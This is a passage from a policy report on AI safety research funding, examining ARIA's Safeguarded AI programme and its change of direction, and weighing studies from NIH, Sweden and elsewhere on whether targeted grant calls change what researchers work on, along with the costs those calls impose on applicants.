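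These freedoms make ARIA weaker evidence about ordinary departments, but perhaps not by much. The procurement exemption matters most for the red team, which ARIA hires under a commercial service contract. A department would normally have to follow procurement law for such a contract. The blue teams receive research funding, and departments can already award grants outside the procurement rules. DARPA, which has a different legal basis, also published a list of precise challenges for AI Forge.

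Some of ARIA's flexibility comes from planning ahead. In an early Safeguarded AI notice on Find a Tender, a government website for public contracts, ARIA offered £2.9 million for 12 months of work and said it might later add money, time or scope to any contract. Every applicant knew this from the start, so ARIA could expand a successful project without giving one team a secret advantage. An ordinary department could say the same in its calls.

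ARIA can also fund people without a host, whom the AI Security Institute would have to match with one. ARIA's *Precision Mitochondria FAQs from the webinar*, written for a biology programme, confirms that the agency can fund "unhosted" individuals. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists two Safeguarded AI projects led by independent researchers.

### How Safeguarded AI changed direction

When ARIA launched the programme in early 2024, it planned to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical work with mathematical guarantees. Some teams would develop the mathematical tools, and others would build specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the work on AI systems. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, that work would have run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

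ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities that ARIA was about to pay for. When he told colleagues that he would probably not choose any of the applicants, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed in a call.

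ARIA had designed its mathematical tools mainly for systems that control physical machines. It then widened its plans for the tools to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents, and opened the cybersecurity call six months later. Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, is now its director.

A funder with a fixed two-year plan might have spent the £18 million on AI systems that were out of date before they were finished. The decision also shows how much ARIA relies on one person's forecast. If progress had slowed, the programme would have had tools but no team developing the AI to use them. Many of the teams preparing applications had also probably spent weeks on proposals that ARIA would never judge.

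### What ARIA gives up in openness

ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law, so a rejected applicant who suspects favouritism has no right under that law to see its emails or reviewers' comments. Directors have to justify their choices inside the agency, and reviewers must withdraw from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest, but outsiders can't easily check either safeguard. NSF, by contrast, sends applicants the full reviews of their proposals without the reviewers' names.

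The eight-week cycles also move important decisions out of the public call. ARIA published examples in May 2026, but a team may be working on something quite different a year later. ARIA partly makes up for this by requiring teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so other experts can check what the teams have proved and under which assumptions.

A body with fewer legal duties can still be more open. ARIA lists its Safeguarded AI projects by name and publicly explained why it cancelled a competition. The AI Security Institute belongs to a department that must answer freedom of information requests, yet it does not seem to have publicly named the winners of the Challenge Fund or explained why the Alignment Project's second round did not open.

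## Whether narrower calls change what researchers work on

ARIA tells its teams fairly precisely what to build, but a funder gains little from precision if researchers would have done much the same work without the call.

A funder that asks for monitors to detect sabotage by AI agents may hope to attract good researchers who have never studied sabotage and who will keep working on it afterwards. A sceptic would expect most applications to come from people who already build monitors, perhaps for credit card fraud, and who change a few paragraphs of a half-written proposal. The funder would then pay for research that was going to happen anyway, and would receive no applications from teams with better ideas that didn't involve a monitor.

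Nobody seems to have measured whether narrower calls change what AI safety researchers work on. The best evidence comes from other sciences, where researchers have compared calls with scientists' applications and publications.

### What it costs to move a scientist

The most useful estimate comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), a study of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Most NIH applicants choose their own topic, but the agency also publishes requests for applications on particular subjects and sets money aside for each.

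Myers paired roughly 140,000 potential applicants with the requests they could have answered, which gave 20.2 million pairs. Only about 11,000 pairs led to an application. He used software to compare the request in each pair with the scientist's earlier papers. The software gives a high score to texts that share rare terms, so two papers about dengue count as closer than two about cells.

He used these scores to measure how much a scientist's chance of applying depended on the topic and how much on the money. A large budget also attracts competitors, which discourages applications, so he estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect and held that number constant. Without this correction, the estimated effect of money was only slightly more than half as large.

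The average chance that a scientist would answer a given request was 0.05%. In one version of the estimate, raising the budget by one standard deviation added 0.04 percentage points to that chance, while raising the similarity between the request and the scientist's past work by one standard deviation added 0.18 points, more than four times as much.

Myers concluded that a funder would have to offer about four times as much money to get a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation. *The elasticity of science* (2018), a Marginal Revolution blog post that reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, puts the extra cost at $1 million a year.

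The distance is small. In one of his examples, a team has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The distance is about the difference between two possible next projects, testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys or testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

Targeted calls may be worth their high price. NIH's targeted grants were about 9% larger in their first year than open grants in the same research area, and about 22% larger when Myers compared grants awarded to the same scientist. But he found that this extra cost "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists applied for the targeted grants.

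That result supports targeted calls, but it doesn't suggest that they create new specialists. Scientists were much more likely to apply if they already worked close to the topic, so NIH may have got good value mainly by finding the right people. Myers also measured productivity by publications, which are a weak measure of whether the research filled the gap NIH had in mind.

### Rejected applicants moved as far as the winners

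Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, followed both funded and rejected applicants to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, a non-profit that issues targeted calls in science, engineering and medicine. The detailed figures are in an earlier draft, Mancuso and Broström (2023), *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, which covers 21 calls between 2011 and 2018, with 1,234 applications and 152 awards.

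The two economists matched applicants with Swedish scientists who could have applied but didn't. They took account of seniority, publications and how close each person's work had been to the call in each of the previous five years. They then compared the text of the call with the papers each group published over the next five years.

Applicants' papers moved towards the call's topic by 12% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants' papers, but rejected applicants moved about as far as winners. Compared with rejected applicants, young male winners tended to move away from the topic, perhaps because they had nearly finished the work they proposed and were ready to work on something else.

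Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal gives people ideas and collaborators that they keep even if the proposal is rejected. If so, the Alignment Project may have influenced some of the roughly 740 teams it turned down. But the applicants may already have been turning towards the topic in work they had not yet published. In the final version of their paper, Mancuso and Broström say they have not definitively separated the two explanations.

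The Swedish result makes other studies harder to interpret. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) found that American scientists with energy grants moved closer to the topic of their grants than similar scientists without them. If most of the comparison group never applied, the difference could come from applying rather than from the money.

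Even so, Popp and colleagues have some of the best evidence that a call can attract newcomers. The effect was largest at ARPA-E, a US energy agency that tries to bring new scientists into the field, and smaller for NSF's general calls. A funder that wants newcomers may have to seek them out.

Two other studies compared targeted grants with open ones. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients and found that those with targeted grants changed their topics more. Both groups tended to return to their old interests when the money ran out. In Norway and Switzerland, the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) found no clear evidence that targeted grants caused larger shifts than open ones, according to RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*

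RoRI found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus than the same researchers' other work. That can be enough for a funder like the AI Safety Fund when it wants a virology test, even if the scientists who write the test go back to their old subject the next year. A funder that wants to build a new field needs at least some of them to keep working in it.

Moving researchers to new topics can also lower the quality of their work. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) warns that such shifts could make research less influential, and cites an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people already working on it. That advice is sensible for a topic with many specialists, but it doesn't help much when hardly anyone works on the problem.

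### Would AI researchers be cheaper to move?

AI researchers can probably change topics more cheaply than the scientists in the NIH study. A single piece of medical laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, as Myers points out, and may be useless for another project. A team that moves from monitoring coding agents to monitoring purchasing agents can often keep the same computers and much of the same software, and a mathematician may need no new equipment.

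Researchers would still have to learn a new subject and give up one they like. But many people in AI safety are early in their careers and have less to give up, so they could be cheaper to redirect. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the NIH study, emphasises that redirecting scientists is expensive once their careers have begun.

NIH may have had to pay more to attract scientists because of the topics it chose. Staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Some of these gaps probably existed because scientists found the topics unattractive. A call on a fashionable AI safety topic would attract people for less money, but it would also be less necessary.

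If grants did have to be four times as large to change what researchers work on, small funds could redirect few people. The AI Safety Fund's 23 grants averaged $400,000. At $1.6 million each, the same money would have paid for about six.

A funder can instead make the call look closer to what researchers already do. The Alignment Project did this by describing its problems in the language of economics, complexity theory and other disciplines. The NIH results suggest that this could attract more applicants than a moderate budget increase would. But it also lets economists apply without changing their research much, which is a problem only if the economics they would have done anyway is of little use for alignment.

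### Funded projects compared with the calls

Lists of winners show roughly how closely funded research follows a call. The table uses lists from NSF, the Frontier Model Forum and UK AISI (*20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*). Each project counts once, under the first main subject in its title or, if the title is unclear, in the funder's summary. Projects whose subject is still unclear are in a separate group.

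| Call | Scope | Funded projects by subject |
|---|---|---|
| NSF safety call, first round | Safety of any system that learns | 5 on autonomous machines or power grids, 4 on general learning methods, 2 on generative AI |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Society and infrastructure, not models themselves | 9 on a particular sector or workplace, 4 on information or privacy, 2 on accountability or learning from incidents, 5 on AI agents, models or computing in general |
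| AI Safety Fund, second round | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content | 4 on agents, 3 on cybersecurity, 2 on biosecurity, 0 on synthetic content, 2 unclear |

Another reader could put a few projects in different categories. The title of SecureBio's project, for example, mentions both agents and large-scale harm, so the project could also count as biosecurity.

The AI Safety Fund's awards follow its requests fairly closely, since nine of the 11 projects are clearly on a subject the fund had named. The California Institute of Technology's project is a less obvious fit. It would use AI to detect "protein mimetic biothreats", presumably harmful molecules that imitate natural proteins. The biosecurity request was mostly about AI models, but it also covered the misuse of biological design software, which a detector could help defend against. A laboratory that already built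 such detectors could probably have applied with little change to its plans.

The Systemic Safety Grants projects strayed further from their stated subject, which UK AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* described as risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models". Five projects, a quarter of the total, name no sector, group of people or harm to society in their titles. One of these, from a team at Oxford, would evaluate and certify AI agents that work inside a computer's operating system, which is close to the model testing the institute already did. Two others study how agents compete or cooperate, a subject the institute had invited.

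A project can also have a title that matches the call without doing the research the call asked for. The University of Edinburgh's "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies" counts as a finance project in the table. The title sounds more like a product for investors than a study of how AI could destabilise markets, although the proposal may well have explained the connection.

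NSF's call did not favour any kind of system, but more of its projects concern machines and power grids than chatbots. This is roughly what one would expect from the NIH results, because researchers in control theory and similar fields already had definitions of safety.

The Alignment Project is not in the table because UK AISI describes only three of the 60 projects in its announcement, chosen to show the range. Those three are still useful for checking what the grantees had done before. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test a new optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers during training. With ordinary optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Their optimiser should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards better-aligned solutions.

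Silverstein developed the method with G. Bruno De Luca before the grant. The grant pays for larger experiments and a test of whether the method helps with alignment, which might not have happened otherwise. The other two projects also build on the recipients' own work. LawZero is building its own system, Scientist AI, and the economists Bergemann and Morris are applying methods they already specialized in.

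The Stanford and economics projects seem to be more than relabelled work, because the researchers will apply their existing methods to a different problem. That description fits LawZero better, which was founded to work on safe AI and would presumably have continued without this grant, though perhaps more slowly.

Schmidt Sciences is not in the table either, because it has not published a list of winners from its 2026 call.

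### What a broad call costs its applicants

Every team that answers a grant call must put work into a proposal, and only a few are funded. A broad call lets more teams apply, so it may attract ideas that a narrow call would miss, but it also leads to more unsuccessful proposals. Mancuso and Broström cite Gross and Bergstrom's (2019) warning that pursuing grants can crowd out senior researchers' scientific work.

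The estimate below uses the Alignment Project's numbers to give a sense of the scale. It assumes that a team spends two eight-hour days on a short application and 20 days on a 15-page proposal, counting everyone who helps. It treats the project's full applications as equivalent to 15-page proposals.

| | Applications | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short applications | 800 | 16 | 12,800 |
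| Full proposals from the shortlist | 101 | 160 | 16,160 |
| Both stages together | | | 28,960 |
| 15-page proposals from every team | 800 | 160 | 128,000 |

Using two stages saves about 99,000 hours, or 62 years of work for one person at 1,600 hours a year. At £50 an hour, a one-stage call would cost applicants £6.4 million, nearly a quarter of the £27 million in grants, while the two-stage call costs them about £1.4 million.

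The time saved depends heavily on the assumptions. If a short application takes five days and a full proposal only ten, the two-stage call uses about 40,000 hours and the one-stage call 64,000.

Fewer than 800 teams would probably have entered a one-stage call, because many would have decided it wasn't worth 20 days. If a grant is worth £45,000 to a team after it has paid for the research, 60 grants are worth £2.7 million. At £8,000 per proposal, about 340 teams could apply before their combined costs reached that total. With two stages and 101 invitations, nearly 2,400 teams could apply.

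A shorter form can therefore attract so many extra applicants that it saves little effort in total. In a simple model by Myers, scientists who could change topic without extra work would keep entering the more attractive competition until it was no better than the alternative. A narrow call limits this because scientists far from the topic would have to do more work to enter.

Applicants to a narrow call don't necessarily have better odds, even when fewer people apply. In the sample Myers used to compare productivity, targeted NIH competitions averaged 25 applications and open ones averaged 367, but their success rates were similar, at 47% and 50%.

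A partial lottery mainly saves reviewers' time, because they only have to decide which proposals are good enough for the draw. It may also save applicants some work, since a team that is confident of reaching the draw gains less from another round of editing. If this cut three hours from each short application, 800 teams would save 2,400 hours in total. A lottery held after teams have written full proposals would save them little writing unless they knew about it in advance.

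Short applications work best if the funder can still recognise an unusual idea. IFP, an American think tank, recommends brief concept notes with feedback from programme staff. It also suggests trying "golden tickets", which let one reviewer advance a project that the others dislike. This could help a team whose idea sounds odd when described in 500 words.

If the Swedish researchers are right about proposal writing, the hours that losing teams spend are not all wasted, because some of that work changes what people study. The effect was somewhat stronger among applicants who passed the foundation's first check, possibly because they had put more work into their proposals. A funder that asks most teams for only 1,200 words may save them time but have less influence on what they study.

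The estimate leaves out the value of the ideas that researchers never submit because a call is too narrow. According to RoRI's *Why researchers change direction*, recent studies show that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half the time. This is a reason not to define a call too tightly around the expected result. But narrow projects can also produce useful surprises, so the figure doesn't show that open calls produce more of them.

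### Rejected proposals and a randomised call

A list of winners reflects the choices of both researchers and reviewers. The AI Safety Fund's published awards would look the same whether 30 teams had proposed work on synthetic content and all had lost, or nobody had proposed any. Its call would have changed what people proposed only in the first case.

A funder could use rejected proposals to tell these possibilities apart, but not to learn what the applicants would have proposed under a different call. To learn that, it would have to vary the call's wording at random. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) did something similar in a survey, asking American academics how hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms would affect their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure.

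A funder could test whether narrower calls change what researchers work on by sending university departments one of two invitations. Both would describe the same scope and criteria, but one would add detailed examples about monitors for AI agents. The funder would consider any proposal within the scope from either group. It could then count the proposals about monitors from each group and check what researchers in both groups published over the next five years, including those who never applied.

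The experiment would need about 1,100 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Sweden, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The funder could use fewer if it adjusted for their earlier publications. Some researchers would also see the other group's invitation, which would make any difference harder to detect.

A partial lottery would allow a different experiment at almost no extra cost. Teams that won and lost the draw should be similar on average, so a later difference between them would probably come from the grant. But all the teams would have read the same call, so comparing them couldn't show whether the call's wording had changed their plans.
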